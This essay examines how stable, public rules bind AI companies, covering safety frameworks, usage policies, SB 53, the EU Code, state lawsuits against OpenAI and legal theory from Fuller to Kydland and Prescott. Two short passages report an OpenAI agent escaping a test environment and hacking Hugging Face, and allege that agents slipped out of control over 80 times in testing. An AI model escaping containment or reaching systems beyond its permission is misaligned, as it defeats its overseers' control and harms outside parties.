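# Stable, publicly announced rules for AI oversight and deployment, and their effect on users and developers

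## What AI companies announce, and how binding it is

Companies that train AI models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT announce which tests a model must pass before release, which uses they forbid, how a model should behave and when they will switch it off. An announced constraint is a published statement by an AI company of what it will or will not do in overseeing, updating or deploying a model.

Companies write their own public rules for AI oversight and deployment and can usually change them at will. Since 2025, California and the European Union have attached legal duties to some of these rules, and in October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over what it had told the public about safety. Researchers, legislators and the companies disagree about how far an AI company should commit itself in advance, and about who benefits when it does.

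A firm that sells software for sorting insurance claims, built on another company's model, is a downstream developer. It has adjusted its instructions to the model's behavior, checked the results and promised its customers a certain accuracy. If the AI company changes or withdraws the model, the firm pays to fix its software, so it needs to know where to find out when that may happen.

### Four kinds of announcement

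AI companies usually call their schedules for retiring models deprecation schedules. OpenAI keeps one in its developer documentation, with shutdown dates and suggested replacements. These schedules cover the shutdown of a model but not behaviour drift, which is a change in how a deployed model responds to the same inputs under the same name.

The firm can consult a published specification, in which the AI company describes how it wants its models to behave and what they should refuse. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its specification a constitution. The firm can learn from it what behaviour the company is aiming for, but not when the next update will arrive.

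A usage policy constrains customers more than the company that issues it. Anthropic's policy lists what people may not do with Claude. It matters to the insurance firm because a new prohibition can end a product, just as a shutdown can.

The fourth kind, the safety framework, is a company's standing document on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and how it responds to the results. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with harmful goals, and AI that automates research so well that progress speeds up sharply. Its readers are mostly governments, researchers and the public, but it can also affect the insurance firm, because a company may delay or restrict a model it judges too dangerous. None of the four kinds is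 meant to warn customers that a model's behaviour is about to change.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Lawmakers have focused mostly on safety frameworks, most of which are based on if-then commitments. In an if-then commitment, a company states that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Capability X is known as the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire".

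The primer uses the example of a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

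Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model has crossed such a line, since that would involve building the weapon, so they use easier tests. If a model does badly on questions strictly simpler than the real task, they can argue that it is still some way from the threshold. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests suggest the capability is near, before it has clearly arrived.

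Companies' commitments varied considerably in how much they settled in advance. By Karnofsky's account, OpenAI's framework in 2024 graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk and allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's framework of the same period also defined levels of dangerous capability, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards each level required.

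Anthropic's current policy sets a specific threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, so effective scale grows ninefold, and a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

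The "then" side is looser. Anthropic lists what it will do on its own at that point, including logging all critical development work and publishing risk reports that outsiders review. It separates these steps from a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic went further in its first framework, pledging to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but dropped that pledge in February 2026.

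### Five properties that people run together

People who call for "clear rules" for AI companies may want any of five things. They may want rules that are made before the cases they govern come up, or rules that are public. They may want stable rules, which seldom change, or change only by a known procedure with notice and reasons. They may want rules specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company kept them, or enforceable rules, which let somebody other than the company compel compliance or penalise a breach.

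Real announcements can have some of these properties without the others. In late September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the accord voluntarily holds them to "robust internal controls". The accord is public and the companies made it in advance, but it is hardly specific and not binding. If the insurance firm negotiated a private contract requiring its supplier to keep one version of a model running for eighteen months, that promise would be specific, stable and enforceable, but other customers could not plan around it because it would not be public.

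Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has only some features of a stable, publicly announced rule. It is public, parts of it are precise, and the company wrote it before the dangers it describes had fully arrived. But Anthropic calls it voluntary and a "living document", and issued five versions between February and July 2026.

Specific rules tend to be less stable, because a precise threshold depends on the current understanding of the danger, which changes. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's change log that it reworded the research threshold within weeks of publishing it because readers could interpret it in two ways, and that it later revised the threshold for novel biological weapons to match the threat more closely. A vaguer promise would not have needed either change, and it would also have been harder to break.

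### From pledges to statutes

The first joint promises were general. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September, and by mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own detailed safety frameworks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

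According to GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, the company frameworks later served as a foundation for an EU code of practice and for laws in California and New York. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published in July 2025, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. California enacted *California SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act.

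Pressure rose again in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The White House accord and the lawsuits followed two months later.

### How an announcement comes to bind

A company that breaks a promise damages its reputation. This penalty doesn't require a court, but it works only if outsiders can see the breach, so the promise has to be public and specific. Anthropic openly relies on this penalty. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

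A contract protects the people who sign it, but a statement on a company's website does not automatically become part of its contract with a customer. Standard terms for online services also commonly let the supplier change or end them. A large buyer may be able to negotiate stronger protection, but the insurance firm probably cannot if it is small.

Laws against misleading statements reach further, because they can make a company liable for a voluntary announcement. They penalise a company for deceiving people about its safety policy, though they do not require it to have one. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, the states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical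 advice and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested the product adequately.

Idaho argues in its complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, that OpenAI's image as a responsible company led consumers to "trust and rely on" ChatGPT more, which brought OpenAI users, data and revenue. On this view, a safety claim is part of what the company sells, and a false one harms the buyer even before anything goes wrong. The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing until better safeguards exist. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve it.

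California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

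The nine suits are weeks old, and their allegations remain unproved. They reportedly challenge broad assurances about safety more than breaches of particular clauses in a framework. If the states win, companies may take more care to do what they announce, but they may also announce less, since a vague statement is harder for a prosecutor to challenge.

Securities law offers a similar remedy to investors, but not to customers who own no shares. In the United States, it prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, which could include statements about safety.

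### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

Some announcements are required by law. SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its criteria for updating the document.

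The statute requires the company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification. The law also sets no standard for the justification. A company may therefore loosen its own threshold as long as it publishes the change and a reason, which it can do up to a month after the change takes effect.

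While a framework stands, though, the company has to follow it. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can bring the case. Reports of the November suit by the Associated Press, NPR and the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) mention no claim under SB 53 and describe older law on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta is asking for an order to change OpenAI's conduct and for the profits it made from risky practices, which is a good deal more than SB 53's capped penalties would offer.

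Anthropic says in its RSP that it handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. A promise that appears only in the RSP may therefore fall outside the company's duty to follow its statutory framework, though Anthropic could still be liable for misleading claims about that promise.

The one provision of SB 53 that is useful to the insurance firm requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. So the firm may learn of a large change on the day it happens. The Act gives it no right to earlier notice, to notice of a model's retirement, or to sue.

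In the EU, companies choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, and those that do not must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls began a year later. Under Commitment 1 of the safety chapter, as reproduced on the same site, signatories create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework and notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.

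The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has drafted a template for companies that want to meet the Code. Its chapter on updating sets out a change procedure, with places to specify which events should trigger a reassessment and what the reassessment should contain, and to keep a changelog. The European duty also changes as practice improves, because it refers to the "state-of-the-art". A company that left its framework unchanged while better practice spread elsewhere could therefore fall short.

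### Commit, stay flexible, or leave it to the law

Supporters of firm commitments argue that early promises are easier to agree on and plan for. Karnofsky argues that people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can accept the same if-then commitment, because the second group expects it to require little beyond testing. Once a commitment exists, engineers know which safeguards they must have ready, and companies may start to compete on them.

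Anthropic now defends flexibility, at least for commitments that one company would keep alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this has not yet happened. It adds that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards will be right for future models. A company could address the first problem by making its promises conditional on what rivals do, but the second requires a good procedure for changing commitments.

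Some would rather not depend on company promises. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently under voluntary frameworks. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged every relevant developer. But the law is also unsettled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that federal attempts to override state AI laws had so far come without a statute. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed that stricter state laws should survive. SB 53 could change too, since from January 2027 a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether the definition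 of a frontier model still fits.

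## What legal theory says: rules, discretion and reliance

Philosophers of law debated fixed rules and free judgment long before AI companies did. Plato, in the *Statesman*, thought rules too rigid for constantly changing human affairs and preferred the judgment of an expert ruler. Aristotle pointed out that lawmakers deliberate for a long time, while judges have to decide at short notice. The ideal of the rule of law grew out of this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes it as requiring people in authority to use their power within settled public norms, not ad hoc according to their own preferences.

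These writers had kings, ministers and judges in mind. An AI company has only some of a government's power over people, so whether each writer's arguments apply to it depends on what that writer thought stable rules were for.

### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out the best-known list of ways lawmaking can fail. He told the story of Rex, a king who tries to give his subjects law and fails in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding every dispute separately, without rules. His later mistakes include keeping his code secret and changing it so often that nobody can plan around it.

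Fuller derived a requirement from each failure. Rules must be general, covering kinds of cases rather than single people. The ruler must publish them and apply them only to what people do afterwards. They must be clear, consistent with one another, and possible to obey. They must also be stable enough for people to guide their conduct by them. Officials must follow the rules as announced, a requirement Fuller called congruence.

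An AI company can fail in the same ways. If it settles each complaint from the insurance firm separately, the firm learns nothing it can use next time. If it forbids automated decisions "with significant effects" and never defines the phrase, the firm cannot tell whether it has broken the rule. Congruence fails when a company publishes a capability threshold and then releases a model above it without the promised safeguards. A government that intervenes without published rules, as in the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, repeats Rex's first failure.

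Fuller held that a total failure to meet any one of these eight requirements leaves no legal system at all, because nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that is secret, unintelligible or different every minute. *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of course notes from Pomona College, objects that a state can have real laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey. It adds that a villain directing evil henchmen would need to meet the same requirements, so it is odd to call them a morality.

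Fuller's practical point holds despite both objections. Anyone who wants to guide people by rules, for good or ill, has to meet the eight requirements to a fair degree. Fuller didn't expect any ruler to meet all of them perfectly, and the requirements can conflict. For example, a company that clarifies a vague clause every month makes its policy clearer but less stable.

In the second edition of *The Morality of Law* (1969), Fuller limited the scope of his principles of legality by separating law from what he called managerial direction. A manager tells subordinates how to serve the manager's purposes, and they have no complaint if the manager drops a general instruction that no longer serves those purposes. Citizens use the law as a framework for their own affairs, so an official who departs from a published rule wrongs them.

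Much of a safety framework resembles managerial direction, since it tells the company's staff when to run tests and who must approve a release. It becomes more like law once outsiders plan around it. The insurance firm plans around the retirement schedule and the usage policy. Hardly any customers plan around the testing instructions, though a government or a rival company may.

### What stable rules protect

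In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that government should act only under rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how it will use its coercive powers and plan accordingly. He compared this to the Highway Code, under which the authorities set the rules of the road and drivers choose where to go. He argued that because the rule-maker does not know whom a general rule will help or hurt, people can plan around it much as they would around a law of nature, without depending on anybody's goodwill.

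This fits the insurance firm well, because it can plan a two-year product around a supplier's known notice period, even a short one, but can plan very little around the supplier's good intentions. But Hayek wanted to limit governments, and he saw private contracts as one of the things that stable law makes possible. His argument identifies what customers lose when a company keeps the freedom to change its products, but it does not show that the company should give up that freedom.

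Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, agreed that stable rules help people plan but claimed less for them. In a 1977 essay, he described the rule of law as one virtue of a legal system among several, distinct from democracy, justice and human rights. He compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. On Raz's account, an AI company could fully meet the standard with a clear, stable and faithfully applied rule that lets it release dangerous models. He still gave the standard moral weight, because a ruler who keeps to known rules treats people as capable of planning their own future. This argument rests on autonomy, so it applies to individual chatbot users as much as to firms.

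*Lost Virtue* (2018), a post on the law blog Double Aspect, contrasts Raz's 1977 essay with his later restatement. In the restatement, he argued that the rule of law is a virtue because it tends to ensure that a government acts with the manifest intention of serving the people it governs. This account applies poorly to companies. A government claims to act for its citizens, while a company also answers to its owners, and its customers know that. A company could come closest by explaining each change with reasons that customers can check against their own interests.

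Fuller's requirement that rules be general adds a third value, equal treatment. A general rule applies to the small insurer and the largest bank alike, so neither gains by knowing somebody at the supplier. This protection is modest, because a rule can be general in form and still discriminate.

Published rules also give people a basis for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that laws tell citizens what to do and tell officials what to do about citizens who fail to comply. A secret rule could guide officials quite well, but publishing it tells citizens the grounds on which officials may hold them to account and lets citizens check the officials' conduct. A customer whom an AI company has suspended can argue about a published clause, but can only plead if the company gives no grounds for its decision. Even a clause that the company rewrites every week would serve this purpose,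 though it would be useless for planning.

### Can these standards apply to a company?

Nicolas Suzor, an Australian legal scholar, thinks private companies should meet such standards when they govern people online. His *Digital constitutionalism* (2016) examined the terms of service of the fifteen largest English-language social media platforms. It looked at limits on the platform's power, procedures for closing accounts, transparency, and ways of changing the rules and settling disputes.

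The platforms did badly. Most reserved the right to close an account at any time, usually for any reason or none. All of them could change their terms unilaterally, and only about half promised to tell users when they did. Several expected users to keep checking the terms themselves. Only Facebook promised users a chance to comment before a change took effect. None set up a formal internal appeals process, and all limited their liability, some to about $100.

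Suzor argues that platforms' terms of service work like constitutions, but the law treats them as consumer purchases. They give platforms the power to set rules for millions of people and rarely limit it. He rejects the reply that this is purely private business, because the state grants the property rights and courts enforce the contracts. He does not want to hold platforms to the full standards of a state, and he accepts that smaller communities may have good reasons to run themselves differently. He proposes judging platforms by five sets of values: real consent, transparency, equal and predictable treatment, due process, and respect for human rights.

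The case against digital constitutionalism starts from the difference in power between states and companies. A state can imprison and tax people, and it claims authority over everyone in its territory. An AI company can at most refuse to serve someone. It also has legitimate interests, such as the freedom to stop selling a product that loses money. Other critics worry that a firm that describes its policies in the language of constitutions may gain some of the legitimacy that constitutions carry, while its users gain none of the protections.

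The analogy seems strongest for usage policies and suspensions, where an AI company makes rules for other people and punishes breaches. It is much weaker for decisions about which models to build or retire, which look like ordinary business choices that also hurt customers.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers another standard, which does not depend on likening companies to states. He argued that people are unfree if anyone has unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that power is never used. The test is whether the people affected can challenge and review decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applied this test and five others to six existing arrangements for governing AI, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. The requirements that decisions be justified to the people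 affected and open to challenge came under strain more consistently than the requirement that the systems be correctable. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost offers them as hypotheses.

### How far customers can leave

Much of the objection to Suzor rests on customers' ability to leave. If the insurance firm can switch suppliers, a supplier that changes its rules carelessly will lose customers, and no theory of legitimacy is needed. Suzor replies that users of established networks cannot easily leave, that platforms hardly compete on their rules, and that consent is real only if people can leave without losing the work they put in or their contact with friends.

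AI services differ from social networks on the last point. The insurance firm can change models without losing contact with anyone, because firms that use different models can still deal with each other. The work of adapting to a model ties the customer to it.

Suppose moving to a rival model would cost the insurance firm $60,000, and its supplier makes a change that costs the firm $2,000 a month. If the firm plans to sell its product for another two years, staying costs $48,000 and leaving costs $60,000, so it stays. The supplier could impose a loss of up to $2,500 a month before the firm would leave. If the firm plans to sell for another three years, staying costs $72,000, so it should leave. The option to leave therefore limits how badly a supplier can treat its existing customers, but the more it costs them to move, the worse the supplier can treat them.

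New customers have more power than existing ones because they have not yet adapted to a supplier. A supplier may promise long notice periods to attract them, and existing customers also benefit if the promise is public and general. This works only if buyers can compare the promises and believe them. It fails where every supplier reserves the same freedom to change, because a dissatisfied firm that switched would face the same discretion again. A firm can avoid this problem by downloading a model whose weights are public and running it on its own machines, where it can keep the same version indefinitely. It then has to pay for the machines and do its own maintenance, and it may have to accept a weaker model.

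Some people affected by AI companies are not customers. Someone whose insurance claim a model rejects did not choose that model and cannot switch to another. Members of the public who would suffer if somebody used a model to make a weapon cannot switch either. The argument from exit is weakest for the announcements that concern these people, which are mostly safety frameworks.

### Legitimate expectations

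Public law offers a specific remedy to people who relied on a government's announcement. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, which English courts have developed and EU law also recognises, a public body may not simply drop a promise or a settled practice. The promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications.

The leading English case concerned Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman. Her health authority moved her and a few other patients into a new facility and promised them a home there for as long as they chose, but in 1998 it decided to close the facility to save money. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1999 that this was an abuse of power. It distinguished three levels of protection. Sometimes an authority need only consider its earlier policy before changing course. Sometimes it must first consult the people affected. In the strongest cases, usually where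 it has promised something specific to a few people, the court decides whether an overriding public interest justifies breaking the promise.

American federal courts give reliance less protection. They do not generally hold an agency to the substance of an earlier policy, but they require an agency that changes course to consider how far people have relied on the old one. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the government's attempt to end a programme protecting immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because officials had not considered that reliance.

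If AI companies were under such a duty, the insurance firm would benefit in a narrow set of cases. For example, if its supplier had promised twelve months' notice before retiring any model and then gave two, the firm could point to a clear promise and the money it had spent relying on it. The supplier would have to show a strong reason, such as a dangerous flaw it could not repair. A user who had grown fond of a model's manner would have no claim, because nobody had promised that it would stay the same. The firm would also have no claim if the supplier had labelled its schedule as subject to change. Anthropic's description of its safety policy as a "living document" would weaken any expectation that a particular clause would remain. A successful claimant would usually win a fresh decision or a transition period, not damages.

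The doctrine binds public bodies, not companies. The nearest private equivalent in the United States is promissory estoppel. It allows a court to enforce a promise without a contract if the promisor should have expected people to act on the promise, they did, and injustice would otherwise follow. It too requires a definite promise, and a well-drafted disclaimer can defeat a claim.

The doctrine may be most useful to AI companies as a model of how to change a policy properly. A company could voluntarily follow the doctrine's middle level by asking customers who had relied on a rule how a change would harm them, then publishing its response. This would take few resources, and a company that did it regularly would learn which of its announcements people plan around.

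### When a rule is worth its cost

Clear, stable rules have drawbacks, which legal writers usually discuss as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Hayek thought one could write a history of the decline of the rule of law by tracing the spread of such vague formulas. Others value standards because they trust the person facing the situation to judge it well.

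Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, turned the choice into a calculation in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). For Kaplow the two differ in when somebody works out their content. The author of a rule does that work once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, everyone who has to apply it does part of the work again, and a court or regulator does it afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write and less to use. A rule is cheaper overall once the number of decisions exceeds this ratio:

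(extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving per decision)

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. The rule costs 80 more to write but saves 4 per decision, so the two break even at 20 decisions. Five decisions would cost 105 under the rule and 45 under the standard, while a thousand would cost 1,100 under the rule and 5,020 under the standard.

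The decisions that count in Kaplow's argument include those of everyone who consults the rule, such as a customer working out whether a planned product is allowed. A usage policy or a retirement schedule guides thousands of such decisions, which is a strong argument for making it precise. Each company decides whether to release a new frontier model only a few times a year, so Kaplow's argument gives less support to a detailed rule there, unless rivals, investors and governments also plan around it. The supplier pays for writing the rule, but its customers pay most of the cost of a vague standard, so a supplier that counts only its own costs will write too few rules.

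The break-even point rises if the rule goes out of date and the company has to rewrite it from scratch each time, while the standard still works. Two versions of the rule cost 200 to write, which raises the break-even point from 20 decisions to 45, and five versions raise it to 120. However, most of the five versions of Anthropic's RSP issued in 2026 surely cost less to write than a new policy would have.

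A company that leaves an old rule in place also bears the cost of the mistakes it causes. Suppose the outdated rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of twenty where a standard would have given the right one, and each mistake costs 40. The mistakes add 2 to the average cost of a decision, which halves the saving and raises the break-even point to 40 decisions. At one mistake in ten, the saving disappears and the rule never breaks even, however often people use it.

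Jonas Schuett and co-authors reach a similar conclusion about governments in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They recommend that regulators begin with high-level principles, such as requiring developers to build and deploy frontier AI safely, and closely supervise how companies comply. Regulators should build up their own expertise meanwhile, and the requirements should probably become more rule-like as knowledge improves. The paper considers how specific the requirements should be, and who should specify them, for nine safety practices, among them capability scaling, model evaluations, the security of model weights and the monitoring of misuse. The answers can differ between practices. For example, a regulator could write detailed rules for protecting weights well before it could do so for dangerous capabilities, because it could copy much from ordinary computer security.

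The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also depends on close supervision to make principles constrain companies, because a principle that a company posts on its own website, with nobody checking, leaves it with discretion. SB 53 goes part of the way by requiring large developers to have a framework while leaving most of the content to them.

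### The case for discretion, and Hart's rules of change

Supporters of discretion object that rules are expensive and that people game them. If a company publishes the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous, its own engineers may be tempted to keep its models just below that score, and if it publishes how it detects misuse, criminals will work around the detector. Rules also become outdated and miss dangers that nobody foresaw. The computing threshold in SB 53, for example, covers harmless large models and excludes any dangerous smaller ones.

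A decision-maker cannot avoid this by ignoring the rule whenever it gives a bad result, because that means judging each case on its merits and using the rule as a rough guide. Nobody else can then rely on the rule. To get the benefits of a rule, a company must sometimes follow it when it would rather not, which is easy to promise in advance but can become hard to do.

Some of these problems have partial answers. Laws address both the public and officials, which suggests a way to limit gaming. A company can publish what it forbids and the penalties, but keep its detection methods private. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in 1969 that modern government cannot do without discretion, which also allows officials to do justice in individual cases. He proposed authorising and structuring it. An AI company could keep discretion over whether to release a model,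 but set rules for who decides, what evidence they must see and what they must publish afterwards.

Even precisely worded rules require some judgment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Raz's teacher, discussed this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do as he does. The boy has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses, how fast he moves or where he puts the hat. A general rule in words would settle more of these doubts, but Hart thought that every rule has some clear cases and some uncertain ones. Anthropic found such uncertainty in its threshold for automated AI research when readers interpreted it in two ways.

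The more important answer to obsolescence comes from another part of Hart's book. Hart imagined a society that had only rules of conduct, such as bans on violence and theft. Nobody in it could settle what the rules were, deliberately change them, or decide with authority whether someone had broken them. Developed legal systems cure these defects with secondary rules, which are rules about rules. Among these, rules of change make it possible to change the law deliberately. They give a person or body the power to bring in new rules and abolish old ones, and often set out the procedure.

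Rules of change can keep the procedure for amending a policy stable while its content changes. An AI company might commit to giving sixty days' notice of any change to its usage policy, publishing a list of the differences, explaining its reasons, and getting approval from its board. The insurance firm would not know what the policy would be in a year, but it would know that any change would come with sixty days' notice and where to look for it. This is less certainty than Hayek wanted, but it is enough for many of the firm's plans.

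The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses this idea. Rost describes its predetermined change control plans, which cover medical products whose software changes after it reaches patients. The manufacturer sets out in advance which modifications it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI company could similarly announce which aspects of a model it may adjust without notice and which tests each adjustment must pass.

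The rules need an exception for new dangers, because a company should not have to wait sixty days to close a serious security hole. Writers on the rule of law have faced the same problem in discussing emergencies. One option is to write the emergency powers in advance, which keeps them predictable, but there is a risk that emergency rules spread into ordinary times. An AI company that does this would need to say what counts as an emergency and who may declare one. It would also need to say when the measure lapses unless the board confirms it, because without a time limit the exception would soon replace the normal procedure.

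A harder problem is that a company can change its rules of change. Suzor recounts how Facebook gave its users a vote on new terms in 2009, with the result binding the company if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012 Facebook proposed to abandon the votes and change its privacy policy. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88 per cent were opposed, but the voters made up less than one per cent of more than a billion users, and the company went ahead. Facebook could use the voting procedure to end the votes without breaking any rule, because it had set the threshold so high that a result could hardly ever bind it.

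A company can make its procedure harder to discard, for instance by writing it into customer contracts or giving an independent body some control over it. A legislature can also set a minimum procedure. SB 53 sets a weak one, because it does not require notice before a change. Even a strong procedure protects customers only from surprise and cannot stop a company from loosening its safeguards.

### One policy change scored

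An invented case illustrates Fuller's requirements. On 2 March an AI company adds a clause to its usage policy that bars customers from using its models to decide insurance, credit or housing matters without "meaningful human review". The clause takes effect in fourteen days. The company also says it will search the past six months of logs and suspend accounts that made such decisions automatically. It still recommends the model for automatic claims sorting in its developer guide, and it has now rewritten this part of the policy three times in a year. In the first month it suspends several small firms but takes no action against two large banks after their executives call.

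The table gives two points where the company meets a requirement, one where it partly does and none where it fails.

| Requirement | What the company did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General | The clause covers all customers | 2 |
| Public | It appears in the published policy | 2 |
| Prospective | Suspensions reach back six months | 0 |
| Clear | It names the fields but leaves "meaningful" undefined | 1 |
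| Consistent | The developer guide recommends what the clause forbids | 0 |
| Possible to obey | Fourteen days is very short for hiring and training reviewers | 1 |
| Stable | Third rewrite in a year, though with some notice | 1 |
| Congruent | The company spares two large banks | 0 |

The total is 7 out of 16, but the sum is a poor guide, because points for publicity don't make up for a firm losing its account over something it did lawfully in November. The retroactive search is the worst defect, since the firm could not have avoided it however careful it was in March. The treatment of the banks is nearly as bad, because it turns a general rule into a private favour.

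The company could fix most of this without changing what it forbids. It could drop the search of old logs, correct the developer guide, say what a reviewer must do, allow three months and enforce the clause against the banks. A procedure that required a list of affected documents would probably have caught the contradiction with the guide before publication. Stability is the only problem the company can't fix immediately, because customers will judge it by how long the clause stays unchanged.

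People whose insurance claims go through the software might welcome the clause even in its clumsy form, because a person would now look at their case. A company that scored 16 by faithfully applying a rule against any human review would treat its customers well but these claimants badly.

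## What formal models predict: promises, races and investment

A published promise protects people only if its maker keeps it even when doing so becomes a burden. Economists studied this problem in government policy long before anyone applied their work to AI companies, and their main result holds even if everyone is honest and farsighted.

### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found that a government does not do as well as it can by choosing the best policy for the situation at each moment, because people act today on what they expect it to do later. This held even if everyone agreed on the goals and the government knew exactly what its actions would do.

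One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams. If people build anyway, the best thing to do is protect their houses. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but not the best one to carry out. Patents have the same problem. After somebody has invented a drug, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, but inventors who expected this would invent less.

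The argument needs only two periods. Society's payoff S depends on the government's policies, p₁ and p₂, and on people's decisions, x₁ and x₂. When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past, so the government treats it as fixed and chooses p₂ so that:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0

The best plan to announce at the start also counts the effect of the expected p₂ on x₁, which adds a term to the left side:

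(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The two plans agree only if this term is zero, which means that people ignored future policy when they made their first decision or that the decision did not matter.

In the flood plain example, a government with discretion can refuse to build dams, but it can't make people believe beforehand that it will refuse. The earlier case for discretion overlooked this problem. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, until 1977 discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker with discretion could always do what a good rule required.

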